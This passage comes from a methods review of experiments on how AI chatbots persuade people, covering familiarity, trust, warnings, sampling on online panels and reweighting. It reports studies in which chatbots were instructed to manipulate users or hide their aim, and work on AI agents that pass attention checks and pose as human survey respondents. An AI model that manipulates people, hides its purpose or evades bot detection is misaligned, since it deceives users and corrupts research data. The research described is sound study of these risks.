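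The evidence on frequency of use is less consistent. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned a chatbot to argue for or against it. The gap between the two groups' average changes in belief shows how far a chatbot can move people overall. The team estimated that this gap was 17.5 points in the least movable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most movable.

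Attitudes to AI were the strongest predictors of whose opinions changed. The gap was 5.4 points wider for each standard deviation increase in trust in AI, and 4.2 points narrower for each standard deviation increase in how often people used it. Age was not a reliable predictor.

Frequent users were harder to persuade in the 2026 research, but not consistently in the 2024 study. The 2026 research had more participants, and they were unsure about their conspiracy theory, whereas those in 2024 believed theirs. Frequent users in 2026 may also differ from the people who took up chatbots early.

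The 2024 regression included familiarity, use and trust together. If frequent use makes people more trusting, and trust makes them easier to persuade, adjusting for trust removes that part of the effect of use. This adjustment helps explain why people differ, but anyone judging a sample of frequent users needs to know how they respond at their actual level of trust.

### Habit, novelty and practice

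Some evidence suggests that using chatbots regularly makes people trust them more. In the study by Yazan and colleagues, participants read about a fictional city that planned a flood barrier and about experts' advice to set aside a budget for its risks. A chatbot then argued that the experts had exaggerated those risks. Participants whose frequency of chatbot use was one standard deviation higher reported about a quarter of a standard deviation more trust in the chatbot's competence, and about the same amount more emotional trust.

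But the extra trust didn't clearly make them easier to persuade. People who trusted the chatbot's competence more lost more confidence in the experts, while those with more emotional trust lost less. Multiplying the coefficients along each path gives effects of about +0.05 and −0.05 standard deviations per standard deviation of use, which almost cancel out. The researchers measured trust after the conversation, so being persuaded could have affected trust, and people who trust AI may also choose to use it more.

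If chatbots persuade people mainly because they are novel, their effects should have shrunk as people got used to them. The same three researchers ran similar experiments on belief in conspiracy theories some time apart, which provides a rough test. The treatment effects were 16.8 and 12.3 points in the two original experiments and 13.1 in the newer one, reported in *Just the Facts*. There is no clear decline, but the newer experiment used GPT-5.2, a much more capable model than GPT-4 Turbo, and the better model could have offset any effect of familiarity. To separate the two, researchers would have to test an older model on people who are now used to chatbots.

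Practice at arguing with chatbots is the least studied of these explanations. It could explain why frequent users were resistant in 2026, but so could newcomers being more easily impressed. The closest direct evidence is about practice in defending a particular belief. In *Just the Facts*, people who had often heard arguments against their conspiracy theory, or discussed it with people who disagreed, were no more resistant than others. However, the estimate was imprecise, and arguing with friends may not prepare people well for arguing with a chatbot.

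Regular use also won't teach people when to distrust a chatbot if they never discover its mistakes. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, students became more wary of a chatbot that gave wrong answers, but only if they learned the right ones.

### Technical knowledge

Most studies ask people to rate their own knowledge of AI, which partly measures how confident they are. Yazan and colleagues asked participants how familiar they were with seven AI-related items. Those who reported more familiarity trusted the chatbot's competence slightly less, but they were more likely to reject the experts' budget after talking to it, which the researchers counted as following its advice. Their confidence in the experts didn't fall significantly more than other participants' did.

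Yazan and colleagues suggest that these participants may have overrated their ability to judge the chatbot's arguments, or may have found the arguments useful without thinking highly of their source. They didn't test either explanation. They also cite earlier research in which people who scored lower on objective tests of AI knowledge were more receptive to AI. Self-ratings and test scores can therefore give opposite results, and being receptive to AI differs from changing one's mind in a conversation with it.

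Correlations like these can't show whether learning more about generative AI would change how easily a chatbot persuades people. To test that, researchers have to teach a randomly chosen group and compare them with people who weren't taught.

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 274 Americans recruited through Prolific. About half spent around 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training, predicting the next word of a text, imitating model answers and picking which of two replies would earn a higher reward. The others watched a video on the history of AI. Everyone then talked to a chatbot that either asked for a donation to Save the Children, asked for money without naming a cause, or steered them towards a particular hotel. Participants knew that the scenarios were simulated and that they wouldn't lose any money.

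The training reduced the odds of persuasion by 42%. If 32% of people would otherwise have agreed to a request, that would bring the share down to about 22%. But the confidence interval runs from a 1% to a 66% reduction, and a reduction smaller than about 41% would not have been statistically significant. Because the result only just passes that threshold, the estimate could easily be too large.

It is also unclear which part of the training worked. Participants were taught how models learn, shown manipulative messages and asked to produce persuasive ones. They rated their AI knowledge higher afterwards, but those ratings didn't predict who resisted the chatbot, and neither did previous experience with AI, expertise or trust. A study of this size could miss a modest link, but the results don't show that students would be harder to persuade just because they know more about AI.

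### A short warning

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a warning of under 60 words. Before talking with a chatbot about politics, some participants read that people can prompt language models to persuade or manipulate, and that the models may present only one side of an issue. The two experiments had 3,208 American participants. They discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1 in the first experiment and one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5 in the second.

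The warning cut attitude change by 48% (interval 37% to 59%). In points, the reduction was 1.8 in the first experiment, 3.2 in the second and 2.1 when the team pooled the results. The pooled reduction is only about a quarter of the 8.4 points by which people without a warning moved on average. The 48% figure is higher because the team converted each result to a percentage before averaging, and attitude change without a warning varied widely between issues and experiments. The warning clearly reduced attitude change, but whether it did so by half depends on how the results are averaged.

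In the second experiment, also telling some participants which side the chatbot would argue for made no clear difference beyond the general warning. The warnings did not significantly reduce trust in AI, which fell by 0.8 points on a 100-point scale (interval from a fall of 2.4 to a rise of 0.7).

A warning read just before a conversation is different from knowledge picked up over years. Someone may know that chatbots can be one-sided but not think of it while reading a fluent argument about housing. Researchers could find out whether experienced users already have the protection a warning gives by testing whether the warning affects them less than it affects newcomers. Because the effects are only a few points, the test would need thousands of participants.

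### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

In the UK experiment reported in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, labelling the chatbot as AI made almost no difference to persuasion. Of the participants who saw the label, 98% remembered it afterwards, but it gave them little new information. In every group, 98–99% said they had been talking to an AI, and 30% of people who saw no label falsely remembered one.

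Telling people the chatbot's purpose roughly halved its effect. These participants saw a card quoting the chatbot's instructions, including an instruction to hide its aim, and a banner repeated the warning throughout the chat. They reported mentally arguing against the chatbot more and found it more manipulative, but they weren't noticeably angrier. They also sent slightly more messages than people who saw no label, so the smaller effect didn't come from leaving the conversation early.

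A similar disclosure reduced the chatbot's effect less in *Just the Facts*. When researchers told conspiracy believers beforehand that the chatbot would try to change their minds, belief fell by 9.1 points, compared with 10.9 without the disclosure. After adjusting for starting beliefs, the estimated difference was 1.8 points, with an interval from a 6.1-point weaker effect to a 2.5-point stronger one. The experiment couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than 6 or 7 points, so it doesn't show that disclosure had no effect. But the researchers estimated a probability of at least 97% that the chatbot kept at least half its effect, which makes a reduction as large as the British one unlikely.

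The British card was more detailed and revealed that the chatbot had been instructed to hide its aim. The topics also differed. A person who learns that a chatbot is promoting a policy has good reason to suspect that it is leaving out the other side, but evidence against a conspiracy theory may remain convincing whatever the chatbot's purpose.

Experienced users probably gain no advantage from recognising an AI, since nearly everyone does. They might gain one from guessing its purpose, but no study described here tested whether they are better at that than other people.

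### What people think a chatbot is

People who know they are talking to an AI can still have very different ideas about what it is. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. Some believed they were talking to an AI and others believed they were talking to another participant, but a language model wrote all the replies. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and were persuaded more.

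Tomaino's explanation is that people see little point in arguing with something that can't change its mind. In pilot studies, participants said AI was harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought its positions were fixed in advance or that it had no real opinions. Regular users may think otherwise. Someone who has often seen a chatbot back down after a mild objection might argue more, or might conclude that winning an argument with it means nothing. These reactions would affect student samples in opposite ways, and there are no data yet on which is more likely.

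*AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment by Esther Boissin and colleagues in which 955 people discussed a conspiracy theory or another doubtful belief with GPT-4o. The researchers told some of them that they were talking to an AI and others that it was an "expert". Belief in the conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points on average and in the other doubtful beliefs by about 6, with no significant difference between the two groups.

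However, only 45% of people in the expert group later described their partner as human. If believing this made a 4-point difference to persuasion, and nobody in the AI group believed it, the two groups' averages would differ by only 0.45 × 4 = 1.8 points. The experiment is therefore better evidence about the effect of the label than about the effect of the belief. The topics also differed from Tomaino's, and this could affect the results. People may defend a conspiracy theory they believe no matter who is arguing with them, but argue about exercise only if they think it's worth the trouble.

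Wardle and colleagues found other beliefs about chatbots in transcripts from the 2024 conspiracy study. Some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive or gullible. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows." Others thought liberals had programmed all chatbots. *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026), a study involving economic misconceptions, supports the idea that suspecting a chatbot of political bias makes it less persuasive.

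Another participant wrote, "I can't argue with a computer." According to Tomaino's explanation, this belief should make people easier to persuade, but the participant was angry and unconvinced. A person who sees no point in arguing can either listen or stop listening. The quotations come from people who resisted, so they don't show how common these beliefs are, but they show why a single question about familiarity leaves out a lot.

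Wardle and colleagues recommend asking people how they see the chatbot before they talk to it. Otherwise, researchers may credit the chatbot's arguments with an effect that came partly from what people already believed about the chatbot.

### When nearly everyone is a regular user

Researchers sometimes check whether familiarity matters by looking for a correlation within their sample. If nearly all the participants are regular users, this check is almost bound to find nothing, a problem statisticians call restriction of range.

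The sample recruited by Yazan and colleagues included seven people who had never used a chatbot. If a study with the same mix of people assigned half of its participants to a control condition, each group would have three or four never-users. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.8 between first and final ratings, the study could reliably detect that the chatbot affected never-users differently from everyone else only if the two effects differed by about 32 points. That is more than twice the average effect in most large experiments.

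The next table shows how many people a study needs to detect a 5-point difference between the effects on newcomers and regular users, under the same assumptions.

| Newcomers in the sample | Total people needed | Number of newcomers among them |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1,136 | 568 |
| 20% | 1,775 | 355 |
| 10% | 3,160 | 316 |
| 5% | 5,980 | 299 |
| 2% | 14,500 | 290 |

The study needs nearly 300 newcomers, however many regular users take part, and 2% of a 60-student sample is about one person. A team that wants to know whether experience matters should therefore seek out newcomers instead of recruiting more people from the same campus.

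The problem also affects correlations with finer measures of use. Suppose use and attitude change correlate at −0.30 in the public, and students' chatbot use varies half as much. Even if each extra hour of use has the same effect on students, the correlation among them will be about −0.16. Detecting it would take nearly four times as many people as detecting the correlation in the public.

The wording of questions can further hide differences in how much people use chatbots. If "daily" is the highest answer, someone who asks a chatbot one question a day gives the same answer as someone who works with one for eight hours a day. Asking how many days and roughly how many hours people used a chatbot in the past week would capture some of that difference.

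### Being familiar and becoming familiar

If a study with enough newcomers found that a chatbot persuaded regular users less, this would not show that using chatbots protects people, because regular users might also be better educated or more interested in argument. In the 2026 conspiracy research by Costello and colleagues, more educated people were slightly harder to persuade, and women were somewhat easier to persuade than men. Any such difference between regular users and newcomers could produce the result even if using chatbots had no effect.

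People with less trust in AI are harder to persuade, but that correlation doesn't mean a warning must lower trust to work. The warnings that Orchinik and Rand tested reduced persuasion without clearly affecting general trust.

To test whether experience with chatbots changes how much they persuade people, researchers could recruit people who rarely use them, encourage a random half to use one every day for a month, and then give everyone the same persuasion experiment. If the encouragement turned half of the encouraged group into regular users, and regular use reduced the chatbot's effect by 5 points, the average effects in the two groups would differ by only 2.5 points. Detecting that difference would take about 4,500 people, even if the analysis adjusted for their earlier ratings, so the study would be expensive.

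If regular users of generative AI are less persuaded by chatbots than other people, for whatever reason, a student sample full of them will underestimate the average effect on the public. The reason matters for predicting how today's newcomers will respond as they gain experience. If the difference comes from education, for example, teaching people to use chatbots won't make them respond like students.

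### Which way a student sample is likely to err

The 2026 conspiracy research allows a rough estimate. Its figures describe the gap between arguing for and against a theory, so if people move equally both ways, each direction accounts for about half. On that assumption, each standard deviation of extra trust adds 2.7 points to a chatbot's effect, and each standard deviation of more frequent use subtracts 2.1. If students were one standard deviation above the public in frequency of use but had the same level of trust, the chatbot's effect on them would be about 2.1 points smaller.

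| Students' trust in AI compared with the public's | Effect on students compared with the public |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation lower | 4.8 points smaller |
| The same | 2.1 points smaller |
| A quarter of a standard deviation higher | 1.4 points smaller |
| One standard deviation higher | 0.6 points larger |

The student estimate would be too high only if students were at least 0.8 standard deviations more trusting than the public. The third row matches the link between use and trust that Yazan and colleagues found. On these figures, a sample of heavy users would probably underestimate persuasion by a point or two.

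This estimate is a best guess and is too uncertain to use as a correction. It assumes that the figures for use and trust can be added together, and that results for American adults discussing conspiracy theories apply to students discussing other subjects. The 2024 study found no consistent link with use, and students in a particular place may trust AI less than their neighbours do. In a study with 30 people per group, chance would usually affect the result more than an error of this size.

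### What to record about participants

A few questions before the conversation would help readers judge how participants compare with other people:

- **Use:** how many days and roughly how many hours they used chatbots in the past week, when they started, and what they use them for. Someone who only corrects grammar with a chatbot may have no practice at disagreeing with one.
- **Knowledge:** answers to a short factual test, as well as a self-rating. The difference between them shows whether participants are knowledgeable or just confident.
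- **Trust:** how far they trust AI in general, and whether they think chatbots are politically biased.
- **Beliefs:** whether they think a chatbot has opinions, can change its position or serves somebody's interests.

Researchers should measure trust before the conversation because the conversation can change it. In the first experiment of the 2026 conspiracy research, trust rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after the chatbot argued for a theory, and by 0.37 after it argued against one. If researchers measured trust only afterwards, they might mistake an effect of persuasion for its cause.

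After the final attitude rating, researchers can ask participants who they thought they were talking to and what they thought the chatbot was trying to do. Asking earlier could make them suspicious. The study's report should also give the dates of the study and the full spread of answers about familiarity with generative AI, since an average can't show whether the sample included any newcomers.

A study with 50 students is too small to test whether familiarity with generative AI matters, but other researchers can pool the students' answers about it with answers from other studies that used the same questions. *Just the Facts* could estimate the role of trust from 2,594 people only because three experiments had used the same question.

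## Recruiting beyond the campus through online panels

A campus has few newcomers to AI and hardly anyone who left school at 16. Researchers who want a wider range of people usually recruit from an online panel, as they did in most of the large persuasion experiments.

### How panels work

Prolific members fill in a profile and choose from a list of studies they qualify for. Researchers approve the payment after looking at the answers. Some companies recruit and pay their own members, while others are marketplaces that pass a study on to many panels, so researchers may know little about where a participant came from.

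Even a large online panel includes only a tiny share of a country's population. Prolific has about 102,000 active members in the United States, according to *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026). That is roughly one American adult in 2,500, and all the members chose to join.

Researchers can correct some of the imbalance with quotas, which cap the number of places for each group. If half the places are for women, the study closes to women once those are full. Quotas on age, sex and party give the sample the right mix of those traits, but they don't control education, interest in politics, use of AI or willingness to spend ten minutes arguing with a chatbot.

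In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,510 Prolific members make economic decisions, some after talking to a chatbot. The sample was meant to match American adults on gender, race and age. Women made up 51.5% of participants and 51.0% of American adults, but 58.7% of participants had at least a four-year degree, compared with 33.6% of adults. Participants were also about five years younger on average.

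Suppose a chatbot moves graduates by 6 points and everyone else by 10. The average effect on American adults would be 8.7 points. The estimate would be 7.7 points from an online panel with 58.7% graduates, and 6 points from a campus sample that responded as graduates do. Even without a quota for education, the panel's error would be less than half that of the campus sample.

Panel members are often heavy users of AI, as in the study by Yazan and colleagues. Sehgal and colleagues surveyed 2,500 Prolific members and found that about 63% used ChatGPT at least weekly. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested an interface that warns people when a chatbot is manipulating them. More than half of its 488 participants used AI daily or almost daily, and only 0.6% had never used it. But the team recruited people who were interested in asking AI for advice, so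 these figures probably overstate use among Prolific members in general. In another persuasion experiment, *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), 36.5% of 2,012 participants used an AI assistant every day and 4.5% never used one.

How researchers advertise a study affects who takes part, and demographic quotas don't correct for this. A listing that invites people to discuss current issues would probably attract a wider range of participants than one that offers a chat with an AI, though the consent form would still have to explain what the study involves.

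Quotas seem to make samples more representative even on traits they don't control. *Representativeness and Response Validity Across Nine Opt-In Online Samples* compared nine sources with 13,053 participants in total. Samples with demographic quotas also resembled the population more closely in other ways, including attitudes, but their participants were often less attentive or honest.

### Random samples and their cost

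In a probability sample, researchers select people at random from a list, so people can refuse to take part but can't volunteer. In the definition Jerit and Barabas (2023) use, the list contains every member of the target population. Pew Research Center, a large American polling organisation, checked estimates from surveys against known figures, such as how many people smoke. Its main result is the title of its report, *Opt-in samples are about half as accurate as probability-based panels*.

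That comparison concerns levels, whereas unrepresentative samples often give roughly accurate treatment effects, as the comparisons by Mullinix and colleagues suggest. Langer (2026), in *Opt-in Online Research*, quotes professional guidance that reporting a margin of sampling error for a volunteer panel is misleading. But a confidence interval for a treatment effect is still valid for the kind of people who took part, because it relies on random assignment.

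Random samples cost more because someone has to contact people who never asked to take part. Pew Research Center notes that small subgroups are especially expensive to reach this way. Suppose a participant costs $3 from an ordinary panel and $30 from a random sample (both prices are invented). A budget of $12,000 buys 4,000 people from the panel or 400 from the random sample. With a standard deviation of 25 points and ratings that correlate at 0.8, the standard errors are about 0.5 and 1.5 points. The ordinary panel gives the more accurate estimate unless the effect on its members differs from the effect on the public by more than 1.4 points. With ten times the budget, that threshold falls to 0.45 points, because larger samples reduce only the chance error.

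### Testing AI against expert persuaders

Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other universities recruited the people to be persuaded in their experiments through Prolific. Their paper, first released in June 2026 and since revised, covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

The team looked for strong human opponents. In a four-round tournament, 1,154 Prolific members competed to change people's minds, and 87 of the best became persuaders in the first experiment. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. These debaters chose the issues and were paid for about eight hours of research. Later, 43 of them spent another eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The 19 professional fundraisers came from a British canvassing firm,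 and a typical one had held about 10,000 conversations with the public.

| Human persuaders | Number | Effect compared with a neutral chat | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Prolific members | 132 | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Tournament winners | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |

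In a direct comparison, the estimated gain from coaching was 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5. Among people who initially opposed a statement, 48% supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to the various groups of humans.

The AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the team held the AI to about the same length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6). Much of the lead therefore seems to depend on how much the AI can write, so it might not carry over to speech or short text messages.

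The fourth experiment measured donations. Each of 2,888 people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, one of 18 professional fundraisers or a neutral chatbot. The fundraisers' firm had collected money for the charity for seven years. Compared with the neutral chatbot, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 6.6 pence.

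The paper describes the AI as more than three times as effective as the fundraisers. That ratio is much less certain than the difference of 14.7 pence (interval 11.3 to 18.1), because the fundraisers' effect could be from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. When participants received another £1 about four and a half months later, the team no longer detected an effect of either the AI or the fundraisers.

### How the team checked its sample

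People could return for several sessions in the first three experiments, and they averaged about four conversations each. By the fourth, they might have worked out what the researchers were looking for. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore checked the results from first sessions alone, and AI was still ahead. Its lead doesn't depend on people getting used to the experiment, although some may already have taken part in many other studies on Prolific.

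Dividing participants in 14 ways, by demographic, political and psychological traits, produced 49 subgroups, and AI's lead was significant in 45 of them. If the overall result had come mainly from young people or from one side of politics, this check would probably have shown it.

But everyone in the 49 subgroups had joined Prolific and chosen to take part. Pensioners who chat with strangers for pay may have little in common with pensioners who never would, and dividing the sample more finely can't show how the second group would respond. The paper acknowledges this. The subgroup check also concerns AI's lead over humans, so it provides less support for the 13.9-point average effect of the AI itself.

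Hackenburg and colleagues argue that effects lasting for months are hard to explain by careless answers or a wish to please. That is a good argument about the 1.9 points that remained at the follow-up, but it doesn't show how much of the other 11 points was real persuasion that faded.

### Automated respondents

Researchers can't see who is answering on an online panel, as they can in a laboratory, so a respondent could be a program. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of attention checks, which are questions meant to catch careless people and bots. It could also guess a study's hypothesis and give answers that supported it. Westwood concluded that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer comes from a person, but added that nobody knew precisely how often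 AI was answering surveys.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) objected in *Reply to Westwood* that completing one survey is much easier than keeping up a false identity over many studies on a panel that checks documents, devices and behaviour. The journal that published Westwood's paper rejected the reply. One of its authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company.

Andrew Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, and colleagues then measured how common AI agents were among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* reports that their detection tool flagged 11–16% of respondents on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. Even the flagged answers looked more like those of traditional bots than of language models. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* notes that Prolific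 funded the study and made the tool. In tests, the tool caught all 125 surveys completed by AI and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. Westwood told the site that outsiders can't verify the results because Prolific hasn't released the tool.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports that between 6% and 41% of respondents on seven platforms failed its tests for AI, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Not all of these failures mean an AI was answering, since people working quickly at home may fail more often than people under supervision.

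Another check suggests that few Prolific respondents are AI agents. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites research by Çelebi and colleagues in which 98% of Prolific respondents passed a video test that only 17% of AI agents passed. If other agents do no better on the test, agents make up at most 2 or 3% of those respondents.

These rates matter because automated respondents can raise or lower an estimate. The table compares automated respondents that ignore the chatbot's argument with ones that guess the hypothesis and report moving by 30 points. In both cases, the chatbot is assumed to move real people by 8 points.

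| Share of respondents that are automated | Estimate if agents don't move | Estimate if agents move by 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.9 | 8.2 |
| 15% | 6.8 | 11.3 |

Panel companies have responded with new safeguards. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, points to identity checks and to bot detection introduced in February 2026. Prolific refunds twice the cost of any response that turns out to come from an AI agent, though this helps only if someone detects the agent. CloudResearch, a rival company, accepts in *AI bots and the real threat to online research data quality* that attention checks alone no longer work, but says patterns of behaviour still distinguish agents from people.

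### People who ask a chatbot for answers

A real person may also get answers from a chatbot. In a persuasion experiment, if a participant pasted in replies from ChatGPT, both sides of the conversation would come from chatbots, and the participant might barely read either. Hackenburg and colleagues disabled copying and pasting in their 2026 experiments.

Sehgal and colleagues measured how often people use ChatGPT to help with online studies by matching the chat histories of 408 weekly ChatGPT users with their Prolific records, which covered 712,930 completed studies. Although 68% had used ChatGPT to help with a study at least once, it had helped with only 1% of submissions, and 5% of the participants accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. About half of the assisted submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, so researchers can't catch them all by inspecting written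 text.

Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 that had a payment decision and broke clear instructions not to use AI.

Other estimates are higher, partly because they measure different things. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 6% of German Prolific members said they used AI to answer studies, but the share of answers that came from AI may differ. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (Xu and Malkin, 2026) found that under 10% of responses on Prolific and over 80% on MTurk were AI-assisted, using surveys with 250 participants in total. Its countermeasures reduced AI use but didn't always improve the data.

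The 1% figure may be too low for persuasion experiments. Assistance was more common in studies that took longer and paid more, as studies with chatbot conversations often do. The figure also comes only from ChatGPT histories, although about three-quarters of the participants used another AI service more than once a month.

### Attention and practice

Douglas, Ewell and Brauer (2023), in *Data quality in online human-subjects research*, found that people on the online panels Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely than undergraduates to pass attention checks, follow instructions and remember what they had read. Each good-quality respondent cost $1.90 on Prolific and $4.36 on MTurk. Students cost nothing but took the longest to recruit. The study used online surveys, so it doesn't show how attentive the same students would be with an experimenter in the room.

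Gordon and colleagues found that differences between types of platform in the quality of human answers mattered several times more than AI agents or AI-assisted answers. Panels that recruit their own members did best and marketplaces did worst.

Researchers who remove inattentive people should do so before assigning anyone to a chatbot, because removing people afterwards can bias the estimate just as dropout does. Conlon and Schwardmann screened out 13.6% of people before the first task. Strict screening could make a sample less like the public, though in the comparison of nine sources, two early attention checks improved the answers without making samples less representative.

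Screening won't remove practised participants, who tend to be good at attention checks. The 408 people in Sehgal and colleagues' research had completed an average of about 1,750 studies in just over three years. Participants this experienced may recognise a before-and-after design and guess its purpose, whereas a first-year student will usually have taken part in only a few studies.

### Choosing between a campus and a panel

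A well-run panel is usually better than a student sample for estimating how the public would respond. If 1% of the panel's respondents are automated, the error in an 8-point effect is about 0.1 or 0.2 points. In the education example, using students instead of a panel added 1.7 points of error. On a platform where 15% of respondents are automated, the error could exceed 1.7 points, and a student sample might be more accurate.

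A laboratory is better than an online panel when researchers need to know exactly who took part and what they did, or want to use sensors. The advantages of each could change quickly. Gordon told Retraction Watch that he wouldn't feel confident predicting the state of online sampling even a couple of months ahead.

### Combining a laboratory with other recruitment

A team can run the same experiment, with the same chatbot, prompt and issues, on students in a campus laboratory and on members of an online panel. Adding a third group, students who take part at home, lets the team separate the effect of who takes part from the effect of where they do so.

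| Comparison | What a difference would reflect |
|---|---|
| Students in the laboratory and students at home | The place |
| Students at home and panel members at home | The people |

A small campus group isn't enough to confirm that students and panel members respond alike. With 60 students and 600 panel members, under the usual assumptions, the margin of error for the difference between their effects would be about 8 points. Researchers should therefore use the panel to estimate the effect and the laboratory to help explain it.

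Researchers can also run studies in person off campus, for example on tablets in libraries, workplaces or community centres. An experimenter can then see that a real person is taking part, and participants needn't be students or panel members. A library that runs computer classes may be a good place to find people who have never used a chatbot. Workers may feel pressure to take part if their employer is involved, so researchers should keep managers from learning who agreed or what they said.

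Each site attracts its own narrow group, so it is better to recruit at many sites. If the true effect varies between sites with a standard deviation of 4 points, recruiting 120 people, 60 at each of two sites, gives the average effect a standard error of about 3.9 points. Recruiting the same number across ten sites, 12 at each, lowers it to about 3.0. At every site, software should assign some people to the persuasive chatbot and others to the control, so that differences between sites don't get mixed up with the chatbot's effect.

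Researchers could invite every fifth visitor to libraries and community centres instead of waiting for people to come forward. Those who agree to take part are still volunteers, but researchers can count how many people they approached and how many refused. For a team that already has 600 panel members, another 60 panel members would reduce the standard error only from 1.22 to 1.17 points. Sixty of these visitors would give at least a rough idea of how a chatbot affects people whom panels rarely reach.

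## Adjusting a student result to describe the public

Researchers who have only student data can sometimes estimate the effect on the public. They work out the effect on each group of students, then average those effects, weighting each group by its share of the public instead of its share of the campus. Statisticians call this reweighting or poststratification.

### The procedure

1. Name the target population, including the country and the year.
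2. List the traits that may change the size of the effect, such as AI use, trust in AI, age and education.
3. Measure those traits in the sample before the conversation.
4. Find out how common each kind of person is in the target population.
5. Estimate the treatment effect separately for each kind of person.
6. Average these effects, giving each kind of person its share of the target population.

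Some studies aim to describe a narrower group than all adults. *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors* (Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues, 2026) recruited registered voters. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (2026) surveyed people who use AI and weighted their answers to match American AI users. Weighting them to match all adults would have made the sample look more like people who don't use AI, though no such people had taken part.

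The fourth step is harder for AI use than for age, because a census doesn't usually ask about chatbots. The same survey combined published adoption rates with census data. If a country has 10 million graduates under 30 and 60% of them use AI, that group contains 6 million AI users. Repeating this for every group gives the makeup of the AI-using population. Persuasion researchers could make this step easier by copying a question about AI use word for word from a recent national survey. Otherwise "heavy user" may mean different things in their sample and in the public figures.

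The number of groups grows quickly as traits are added. Four traits with three levels each make 81 groups, so a sample of 200 students would average two or three per group. Researchers often use raking instead, which adjusts the weights until the sample matches the population on each trait separately. The shares of graduates and of over-60s will then be right, but the share of graduates over 60 may not be.

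The procedure assumes that the listed traits capture every difference between students and the public that changes the effect. If AI use is the only listed trait, students who rarely use AI must respond, on average, like other light users. That could easily be false, since a 20-year-old who avoids ChatGPT on principle may have little in common with a pensioner who has never had a reason to try it. The procedure also assumes that every kind of person in the public appears in the sample.

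### A worked example

Suppose 200 students take part in the road-charge experiment, and the chatbot has a larger effect on light users of AI than on heavy users. All the numbers are invented.

| | Heavy users | Light users |
|---|---|---|
| Students in the sample | 180 | 20 |
| Treatment effect | 4 points | 10 points |
| Standard error of that effect | 2.2 | 6.7 |
| Share of the students | 90% | 10% |
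| Share of the public | 40% | 60% |
| Weight of each student | 0.44 | 6 |

The average effect on the students is 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6 points. With the public's shares of heavy and light users, it is 0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 10 = 7.6 points. Each student's weight is their group's share of the public divided by its share of the students, so one light user counts as much as 13.5 heavy users.

The standard errors assume that attitude change has a standard deviation of 15 points and that half of each group talked to the control chatbot. For n people, the standard error is then 2 × 15 ÷ √n, which gives 2.1 points for all 200 students. The standard error of the adjusted estimate is

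√(0.4² × 2.24² + 0.6² × 6.71²) = 4.1 points.

The interval runs from 0.4 to 8.8 for the students and from −0.5 to 15.7 for the public. The adjusted effect is larger but no longer statistically significant. The 20 light users account for about 95% of the adjusted estimate's variance (the square of its standard error) because they represent 60% of the public.

The effective sample size expresses this loss as a number of people. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights, here 40,000 ÷ 756, or about 53. A random sample of about 53 members of the public would therefore have been as precise as the 200 students, without requiring the assumption that AI use is the only trait that matters.

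Even if 4 and 10 points are the true effects, the unadjusted average can be the more accurate estimate for the public. It is biased 3 points too low, but it varies less by chance than the adjusted estimate. Its typical error from bias and chance together is √(3² + 2.1²) = 3.7 points, compared with 4.1 for the adjusted estimate. Adjustment gives the smaller typical error only with more than about 280 students.

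In a real study, researchers wouldn't know that the effects differed by 6 points. The interval for that difference runs from about −8 to 20, so the data from these students can't show that heavy and light users respond differently.

### What weighting costs in practice

Survey companies often supply weights with their data. A team of political scientists tested how these weights affected 92 experiments on partisan politics that they had run through YouGov over five years, each with between 145 and 504 people. Weighting raised the standard errors by 32% on average, which is like losing about 43% of the participants. The number of significant effects fell from 65 to 52. The weighted and unweighted estimates differed by no more than chance would produce, so weighting reduced precision with little benefit.

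The team concluded that unweighted results are usually good enough when a sample is broad and well recruited. They suggested first testing without weights whether the treatment has any effect, then using weights to estimate the size of that effect in the population. If the weighted and unweighted estimates clearly differ, researchers should find out who responds differently.

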